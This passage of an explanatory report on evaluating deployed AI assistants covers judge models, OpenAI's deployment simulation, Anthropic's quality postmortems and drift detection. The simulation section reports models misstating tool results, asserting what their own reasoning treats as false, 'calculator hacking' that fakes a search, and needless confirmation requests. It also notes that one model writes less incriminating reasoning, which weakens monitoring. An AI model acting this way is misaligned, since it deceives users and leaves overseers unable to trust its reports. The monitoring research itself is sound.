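Separate calibration for each model helped but didn't solve the problem. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8. The correction formula gave intervals too wide to use. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, an operator should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.

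A much smaller change would mislead the retailer. Suppose its old and new models both break the refund rule in 0.5% of answers, but the judge's specificity is 98% on the old model's answers and 97.8% on the new model's. If the retailer still uses 98% for the new model, it will estimate that model's violation rate at 0.73%, which is almost 50% too high.

### An audit at a government help desk

A very large model judged *RAGAL*, the technical support assistant at a Romanian government agency, by comparing its proposals with the way staff had resolved real support tickets. The model ran on the agency's own computer and took about nine minutes per verdict. The RAGAL team checked the judge by hand.

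People reviewed 45 of the judge's 151 verdicts. Of the first 21 under the corrected instructions, about 76% were sound. It was least reliable at the ends of its scale. It scored five tickets as outright disagreements with the real resolution, and reviewers had already overturned three of them. Because the team deliberately chose many extreme verdicts for review, the audit doesn't give an error rate for all 151.

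The judge's grades also failed to reflect an improvement. After engineers changed how the assistant retrieved old tickets, its answers to 27 database questions contained 83% of the key table and procedure names from the real resolutions, up from 46%, measured by exact text matching. The judge's average grade for the same answers fell from 4.63 to 4.41 out of 5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The grades had little room to rise because they were already close to the maximum before the retrieval change.

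The team now uses the judge's averages to decide which parts of the system need work. A person must confirm any individual verdict before anyone edits the documents.

### People change their minds about the criteria

All of these checks treat the human label as correct, but people change their minds about what counts as a violation as they read more answers. The retailer's staff might at first accept "you may be able to get a refund if you contact the shop". After reading 50 complaints from customers who took it as a promise, they might decide it breaks the rule.

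The judge then looks worse even though it hasn't changed. Suppose the new definition adds 300 answers a day to the 500 that staff already counted as violations, and the judge passes all 300. Its recall falls from 90% to 56%. If the retailer keeps using the old labels, it will keep reporting 90% for a definition it no longer uses. The Romanian team likewise replaced its first scoring standard only after people had read some of the judge's verdicts.

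When the definition of a violation changes, staff should therefore record the date, relabel the affected test cases and measure the judge again. Otherwise, someone may see a jump in the graph of violations on that date and blame the assistant.

The way staff collect labels can also make the software they are testing look more accurate than it is. Ravikumar first gave the human labeller only the catalogue entries that a matching program had found. The labeller couldn't notice entries that the program had missed, so the program's measured recall was 100%, and Ravikumar discarded the labels. In the second round, the form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced the labeller. The retailer should hide the verdict until staff have made their own decision.

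Even careful people disagree about the quality of answers. When three experts grouped answers of equal quality for Yang and colleagues, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. An operator cannot expect an automatic judge to match a standard that its own staff apply inconsistently.

### Narrow questions and regular human samples

Defenders of judge models accept these errors but argue that an operator can measure them and keep them small. They recommend asking judges narrow questions, partly because people agree more easily on whether an answer promised a refund than on whether it was helpful. Ren and Ahn's judges also agreed more often on factual questions than on overall outcomes.

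They also have people check a regular sample of the judge's verdicts. If the retailer's staff read 200 of a day's 2,440 flagged answers, they will find about 37 violations. From this they can estimate that the judge caught between roughly 320 and 580 violations that day, a far more useful result than the correction formula can give for the same work.

Checking what the judge missed is harder. Only 50 of the 97,560 unflagged answers are violations, so a sample of 500 will usually contain none. Even then, the judge could be missing up to about 585 violations a day, which would put its recall below 50%. The retailer can also run the judge on its regression set of confirmed violations, but this measures recall only for the kinds of failure staff have already found.

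The defenders' best response to the false alarms is to run the judge on fewer acceptable answers. Suppose all 500 violations occur among 6,000 answers about orders more than 30 days old, which ordinary code can pick out by date. With the same recall and false positive rate, the judge would catch 450 violations and raise only 110 false alarms, for a precision of 80%. It might then be good enough to hold an answer back while an employee reviews it. But these answers are also the hardest to judge. If the false positive rate among them is 10% instead of 2%, precision falls to 45%. The retailer would need a separate set of human labels for late refunds to find out which figure applies.

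## Can tests before release replace evaluation after it?

Judges and human labels measure the retailer's failure rate only after customers have received the wrong answers. Many engineers would rather find the failures before they release a new model or prompt. If the tests contain the requests that customers send, in the right proportions and large enough numbers, the live failure rate should be close to the rate in the tests. Continuous evaluation would then mostly confirm a figure the retailer already had.

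Before release, the retailer could also run 200,000 tests in one batch and keep the old version if the results were bad. Scoring that many answers after release would take 500 days at 400 a day.

Ordinary test sets don't predict failure rates in production well, because engineers usually pick prompts that are difficult or dangerous. A model that fails on 10% of such prompts will not necessarily fail on 10% of customers' prompts. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently as a result.

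### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a test that largely avoids both problems. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) summarises the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

Suppose ChatGPT runs on GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to replace that model with GPT-5.4. The software draws a random sample of real conversations with GPT-5.2 and removes information that could identify users. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, discards GPT-5.2's reply and has GPT-5.4 write a new one. An automatic audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A judge model then checks them for 20 known kinds, such as hateful content and false claims to have finished a task.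 The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast for that kind. After the release, the same judge scores real GPT-5.4 conversations to check the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the live results.

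When asked to tell tests from real use, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations (5.4%). It labeled 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional test sets as tests.

### How good the forecasts were

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the retailer's simulation predicted 500 wrong refunds a day and was off by that factor, the true number would be about 330 or 750. Half of all forecasts would be further off. OpenAI says the largest errors are roughly ten times the typical one.

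Williams and colleagues found that the simulation's forecasts were better than OpenAI's usual safety tests at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The usual tests consist of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly, and cover nine kinds of forbidden content. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the usual tests in 7 (54%).

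Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods gave different results in only five of them. The simulation was right in all five, but if the methods were equally good, one or the other would be right in all five about one time in 16. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where the usual tests found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the usual tests nine times, which is little better than chance.

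It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average across all 20. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

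| Misbehaviour | Live rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

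Testing before release worked in the first row, where the simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. But in the last three rows it predicted improvements where the problem got worse, and only measurements after release revealed the errors. The simpler forecast also depends on live measurements, so an operator that stopped continuous evaluation would lose it too.

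Calculator hacking is a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. It began with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new form of misaligned behaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT conversations from these releases. They found it by auditing simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so the simulation would have revealed it before release, but they ran that audit in hindsight. The result is encouraging for one fairly common behaviour, but it does not show how many rarer ones an audit would miss.

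### Tools, rare failures and later turns

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the live rates, but the worst errors remained. These errors therefore came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since corrected.

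Tools are a more lasting problem. If the retailer replays a refund conversation, the assistant must not pay the customer again, so the retailer needs a substitute for the payment system. OpenAI faced the same problem with about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff, so it had another language model simulate the tools' replies.

To test how realistic these replies were, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. After that, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Both the judge and the simulator were versions of GPT-5.4, and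 the researchers had improved them against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still be able to tell the endings apart.

The simulation also replaces only one reply in each conversation. It can show whether the retailer's assistant would grant a refund at that point, but not whether an early wrong assumption would cause errors in the next five replies. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. That may not hold for an assistant whose replies depend heavily on its earlier ones.

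Any test that relies on a sample can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million messages, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. The retailer's daily sample of 400 live answers would be far less likely to contain one, so rarity is not a reason to replace the simulation with continuous evaluation. OpenAI uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests to look for rare but serious failures.

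### Checks by outsiders

OpenAI tested its own models, using its own private data and judge. Because the same judge scored the simulated and the live replies, some of its errors would not show up in the comparison. If it missed half of the cases of some misbehaviour in both sets, the forecast could match the measured live rate, but both would be half the true rate.

Outsiders can't repeat the work with ChatGPT's private conversations, so the researchers tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to publication in return for free access. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

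Errors were much larger than average for some kinds of behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, identified six categories that seemed most connected with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is not surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, and hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

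Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed when they used a different judge, but that one came from OpenAI too.

The retailer is in a better position than these outsiders because it has its own customers' conversations. It can replay last month's messages with a new model if its privacy terms allow it. It would still need people to check the judge.

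### What OpenAI does after testing

OpenAI has used the simulation in later releases but has not treated it as sufficient. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the method "still experimental" and warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all of the problems were minor, such as acting when the user had only asked a question.

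OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still began to monitor all outside use of Astra with tools for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. It also warned that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which could cause both the simulation and the live monitoring to miss more misbehaviour.

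Even an accurate forecast may not stay accurate. Williams and colleagues followed the earlier models week by week and found that the typical variation in a misbehaviour's rate while a model was in use was larger than the typical change between successive models. OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during those periods, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, an operator that measured the rate only before release would have missed these changes.

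### Three faults in Claude's servers

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run its models. If the retailer had built its assistant on Claude Sonnet 4, the assistant could have passed thorough testing in July and still become worse in August, without any change to its prompt, its documents or the model.

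The first fault began on 5 August, when some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. At first, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, which sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

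The second fault came from a wrong setting on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so someone writing in English might find a Thai word mid-answer. Programmers sometimes got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault arose at about the same time from an attempt to improve the way Claude selects tokens. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, a bug made this method return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most likely token. If the retailer's assistant gave "cannot" a 95% chance in "you cannot get a refund" and the software dropped that word, the assistant would have to choose another, perhaps "can". A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed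 the underlying problem.

Before releasing these changes, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong line of code and then corrects it can still pass a coding test, although the user has a worse experience. With the third fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

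User reports were the main sign that something was wrong, but they were hard to interpret. At first they looked like normal complaints, and they did not become frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation until late August. Because the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, the reports did not suggest a single cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. Later reports directly helped Anthropic fix the third fault. It had already reversed the change behind that fault for one model, Haiku 3.5, and it did the same for Opus 3 after users described similar trouble there.

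Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect customers, but they kept engineers from examining the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Faults that produce error messages are much easier to notice. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began to fail on 16 June 2026 at 17:23 UTC, with the failure rate reaching about 10%. Anthropic had announced an investigation by 17:29. In August 2025, by contrast, the software returned answers as usual, but their quality had fallen.

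Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and by testing for unexpected characters whenever it deploys a change. It replaced the approximate method of selecting tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy, and to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

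Continuous evaluation might not have caught the first fault early. Suppose 5% of answers normally fail, but 55% fail when they come from the wrong servers. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises only from 5% to 5.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, an operator would need to score about 19,000 answers, which would take 47 days at 400 a day. In the worst hour, the failure rate would be 13%, and scoring about 65 answers would be enough. Recording which type of server produced each answer would help much more, because an operator could then detect the difference from a few dozen answers that the long-request servers gave to short requests.

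### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users again complained of worse answers, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes in the software around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium reasoning had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic knew about this tradeoff from the tests but misjudged what users wanted. Users said they preferred better answers by default and would choose less reasoning for simple tasks, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

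The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. The software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for its earlier decisions. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and some complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug also used up the limits faster, because the shortened history no longer matched the stored copy that makes repeated requests cheaper.

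This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and a period of use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most sessions, also made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

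The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction in the system prompt to shorten Claude's writing. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

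A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means that the share of tasks completed falls from 80% to 77%, a comparison with 500 separate tasks for each version would detect it only about three times in ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 2,300 tasks for each version, though fewer might be enough if both versions attempted the same tasks. The choice of tasks also matters, because a limit on length may do no harm in short exercises but considerable harm in long ones.

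As in 2025, the early complaints looked like normal variation, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic says it could make the fixes because users submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples. It now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. For every change to the system prompt, it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model and test the effect of each line. It will also give changes that might reduce quality a longer trial period and release them gradually.

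Anthropic is also improving its automatic code review. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code from March and the related code it needed for context, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Which tests could have caught the faults

Better tests before release could probably have caught several of these six faults. The table suggests a check that might have revealed each one.

| Fault | Days until the first fix | A check that might have revealed it |
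|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 | Scoring live answers separately for each type of server |
| Nonsensical tokens | 8 | Searching live answers for unexpected characters |
| Most likely token dropped | 9 or 10 | Repeating the same prompts at many batch sizes before release |
| Less reasoning by default | 34 | Trying both settings with a small group of users first |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 15 | Leaving a test session idle for an hour, using the public version |
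| Length limit in the prompt | 4 | Running the broader evaluations before release |

Such a list is much easier to draw up after the event. Anthropic's engineers would have had to think of an idle session, an unusual batch size and many other conditions that turned out to be harmless. A later change to live traffic also made the first fault grow, so a test on 5 August could not have measured its eventual size.

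The two reports don't show how often tests before release fail. They cover only faults that Anthropic found and decided to publish, not the bad changes its tests stopped or the faults nobody noticed. A company that publishes nothing may have just as many faults. OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is another public case, but it doesn't help estimate the total.

Still, a few cases are enough to show that thorough tests can miss problems. They also suggest how the retailer could divide its effort. Before it changes the model or the prompt, it could replay 100,000 stored conversations through the old and new versions, using a substitute payment system, and compare the results. In the week after the release, it could score 1,600 live answers a day instead of 400, and would then probably notice a doubling of wrong refunds within one day rather than four. After that week, it could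 keep scoring 400 a day in case its provider changes something without telling it.

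## Is drift detected before it does harm?

After a release, the retailer keeps scoring 400 answers a day in case its provider changes something without notice. Such a change rarely produces an error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies silent failures in AI systems, puts the detection time at 24 hours to several weeks. The delay depends largely on what has changed, because each kind of drift appears in a different signal.

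### Five sources of drift

| What changes | Example at the retailer | Signal that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The users' requests | Gift questions rise from 2% to 15% after Christmas | The mix of request types |
| The hosted model or its servers | The provider puts a different model behind the same name | Answers to fixed prompts that the retailer sends every hour |
| The operator's prompt, documents or software | Someone edits the refund page | Version numbers in the traces |
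| The world | A courier starts charging for returns, and the assistant still calls them free | Comparison with a current outside source |
| The judge | The provider updates the judge model | The judge's verdicts on a fixed set of stored answers |

Customers cannot affect the answers to a fixed prompt, so a lasting change in those answers points to a change by the provider. Chishti and colleagues add that an update can make a hosted model refuse requests it used to handle, or write output that other programs cannot read. A jump in refusals or format errors may therefore also be a sign of an update.

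The retailer can also check the judge this way, by having it rescore the same 500 stored answers every week. The answers don't change, so any shift in the scores beyond the judge's usual variation comes from the judge.

Version numbers reveal an operator's own changes only if the operator assigns a new number to every change. Three times in 2025, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, received a version with a modified system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

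Facts that change in the outside world are the hardest to track because nothing inside the system changes. Giving the assistant documents helps only if someone keeps them current. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out in *RADE* that an answer drawn from an old document can look better supported than it is because it contains citations.

### Measuring a shift

Suppose the retailer's assistant normally answers 80% of requests, passes 15% to an employee and declines to deal with 5%. One week the shares are 74%, 18% and 8%. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, use to compare a model's answers under different conditions:

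distance = ½ · Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Here p(i) is the old share of outcome i and q(i) is the new one. The absolute differences are 6, 3 and 3 points, which add up to 12. Half of that is 6, so the distance is 6 percentage points, which means at least 6 in every 100 requests now end differently. Halving the sum avoids counting each of these requests twice, once in the category it left and once in the category it joined.

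The distance does not show why. Suppose the assistant handles gift questions worse than others, and they rise from 2% to 15% of requests.

| | Answered | Escalated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift questions | 35% | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| All other questions | 81% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| Total when 2% are about gifts | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Total when 15% are about gifts | 74% | 18% | 8% |

The assistant handles each type of request exactly as before, yet the totals move by the full 6 points. An engineer who blamed the provider would waste days, so the retailer should calculate the distance separately for each type of request before looking for a fault in the model.

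The distance can also be zero when the assistant's behavior has changed. If the assistant starts granting every late refund it used to refuse politely, the software still records those requests as answered.

### Ordinary variation and slow shifts

Two normal days also differ, so the retailer has to find out by how much before it can call 6 points unusual. If it compared random samples of 400 requests from two identical days, the distance would average about 2.8 points and reach 6 points about 4% of the time.

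The retailer does not need to sample, because its software records how every request ended. With 100,000 requests a day, random variation accounts for only about 0.2 points. Weekends, sales and deliveries have a much larger effect. Comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays removes some of that variation, and the distances between ordinary Mondays give the retailer a baseline. A distance of 6 points is worth investigating if ordinary Mondays usually differ by around 1.5, but not if they often differ by 5.

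A small lasting shift may never stand out on any single day. Engineers can find it with a running-total chart, often called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose the share of escalated requests averages 15% and normally varies by about 1 point from day to day (one standard deviation). The retailer wants to notice a lasting rise to 16%. Each day it updates a total:

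S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − 15.5)

Here x is the day's escalated share in percent, and 15.5 is halfway between the usual level and the level the retailer wants to notice. On normal days the total tends to fall back to zero. If the next four days bring 16.2%, 15.4%, 16.6% and 15.9%, the total goes from zero to 0.7, 0.6, 1.7 and 2.1. The retailer raises an alarm when the total passes 5.

With these settings, and if the daily figures are independent and follow a bell curve, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 days and detects the rise after about 10 days on average. A simpler rule that raises an alarm when a single day exceeds 18% gives a false alarm about once in 740 days but takes about 44 days to detect the same rise. At 1,000 extra escalations a day, detecting the rise 34 days sooner saves the retailer's staff about 34,000 conversations.

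*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such methods in general terms. The alarm goes off at the first time t when a statistic W(t), calculated from the data so far, exceeds a limit b. The operator chooses b based on how many false alarms to accept under normal conditions.

That choice becomes harder the more often the operator tests. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run every hour, has about a 71% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a day, if the hours are independent. To average only one a month, the retailer would have to cut the chance per test to about 0.14%, and the stricter limit would miss smaller changes. Watching several measures at once makes false alarms more likely still.

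### An old argument about ChatGPT

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. They reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers and at writing code that ran without editing. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had degraded its model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had confused a model's behaviour with its ability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 non-prime numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version usually did the calculation, so GPT-4's usual answer had changed but its ability had not declined. In the coding test, the June version lost marks for adding explanatory text around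 its code, and the test did not check whether the code was correct.

OpenAI replaced both models long ago, but the mistake is easy to repeat. If the retailer's fixed prompts contained only refund requests that the assistant should refuse, a new model that refused every refund would look like an improvement. The critics also accepted that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model is as capable as before. For example, a program that expects only code will fail if the model starts adding explanations.

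The 2023 study compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled with different dates, so it could not show how often a provider changes a model while keeping its name.

### Watching a hosted model from outside

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such unannounced changes during 2025. They sent the single letter "x" to a hosted model, asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the provider reported for the most likely tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than sampled text. If a change lowered a token's probability from 50% to 45%, an engineer who saw only the chosen tokens would need more than 1,000 replies from each version to detect it reliably, while the reported probability would show it almost directly.

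Like a model's answers at temperature zero, those probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. The test therefore averages each token's log probability (the natural logarithm of its probability) over several requests, and compares the averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) · Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Here a₁(i) and a₂(i) are token i's averages in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. To find how large S gets by chance, the software shuffles the requests between the two periods many times and recalculates S each time.

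The researchers first tried the test on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test using algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compared longer answers. It could often detect a single step of extra training, but it was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a training method that makes much smaller changes to a model. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with token probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer answers.

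They then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months, making roughly 375,000 comparisons. An ordinary 5% threshold could have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms, so they raised an alarm only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7.

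They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had nine changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19. The OpenAI endpoints had only 6.9 years of monitoring combined, so their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37 changes.

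No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. The researchers had written to several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside these companies can tell how many of the 37 were real or how many smaller changes the strict threshold missed.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) therefore describes a test that uses only the text of the reply. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

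The software sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different replies. It then records 50 replies to each of five prompts as a reference. To check for a change later, it sends each prompt three more times and compares the replies with the reference.

On a similar set of altered models, this test reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The closest text-only competitor scored 0.88 and cost $67. Checking token probabilities is still cheaper where a provider reports them, but part of the price difference comes from making fewer requests. The $2.20 covers 15 requests an hour, while the $0.14 for token probabilities covers one. Ten probability readings an hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

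The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company began sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Two other changes may match another entry there.

Neither test can show whether last month's model was the one the provider advertised. If the model is open, an operator can compare the provider's version with its own copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. For each prompt, the operator requests one answer from the provider and many from the trusted copy, then ranks the provider's answer among the others by how probable its tokens are. If the two models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly.

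### A change is not always a loss

A provider may have improved the model, moved it to other chips or made a harmless change. In one of the 37 cases, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

Some changes are so frequent that an alarm for each would be useless. OpenAI returns an identifier with some replies that is supposed to show which configuration of its system produced them. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these identifiers between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt repeatedly to six model names. They saw between 37 and 223 different identifiers for each name, even when the name included a date meant to fix the version. The most common identifier never made up more than 18.8%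 of a model's replies, so the replies to two random requests to the same model would have different identifiers more than 80% of the time.

An identifier can change when the servers change but the model does not. Chauvin and colleagues found no suspected changes on OpenAI's endpoints, which fits that explanation, though their finding comes from an earlier period. An operator should therefore run its regression set when it detects a change, and use the results to decide whether to switch models or do nothing.

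A test that checks only the first token can also miss a harmful change, such as a setting that makes answers end too early. Faults that affect few requests are also easy to miss. When Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests, 24 hourly test requests would have had only about an 18% chance of producing even one faulty reply.

### Comparing live requests with the test set

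Fixed prompts can't show whether customers have started asking different things. To find that out, an operator has to examine customers' requests, but privacy rules may forbid its engineers to read them. Microsoft faces this problem with an office software suite that has hundreds of millions of users. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's response, a system called ProxyDrift.

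After each session, a language model inside the protected environment describes the user's request with labels from a fixed list. The 21 descriptors include the purpose of the request, its subject, its tone and the type of document the user wants. Ordinary code fills in four of them, such as length and language. Only the labels leave the protected environment, and the software counts them every day.

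ProxyDrift then compares the labels of live requests with those of the test set. For each descriptor it calculates:

alignment = max(0, 1 − d / d₀)

Here d is the distance between the two sets of shares, and d₀ is the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the labels. If d is 0.2 and d₀ is 0.5, the alignment is 0.6. Alignment is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. The overall score gives more weight to descriptors that experts consider important and less to those that largely repeat others.

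Microsoft staff wrote the old test set for creating Excel files by hand over the product's lifetime. It scored 0.284 against a week of live requests from April 2026. The researchers then used software to draw about 1,000 combinations of labels in realistic proportions, and this set scored 0.917. A language model can write artificial requests from these combinations.

The difference affected the quality scores too. A judge model gave answers to the matched requests an average of 3.71 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.29 on the old set, and 3.44 for reliability, compared with 3.85. An engineer who trusted the old set would have overestimated the product's quality. Part of the gap could come from the artificial requests, which may be harder or less clear than real ones.

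The high alignment score is also less impressive because the software built the new set to match the same labels that the score measures. ProxyDrift cannot detect a change that none of its 21 descriptors covers. An update to the model that assigns the labels will also look like a change in the users. An operator can guard against this by relabelling a fixed set of requests, just as they would rescore fixed answers to check a judge.

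The published comparison covers a single week, so it shows that a test set can become very unrepresentative of real use, but not how quickly the system would detect a new trend.

### Outdated answers about voting

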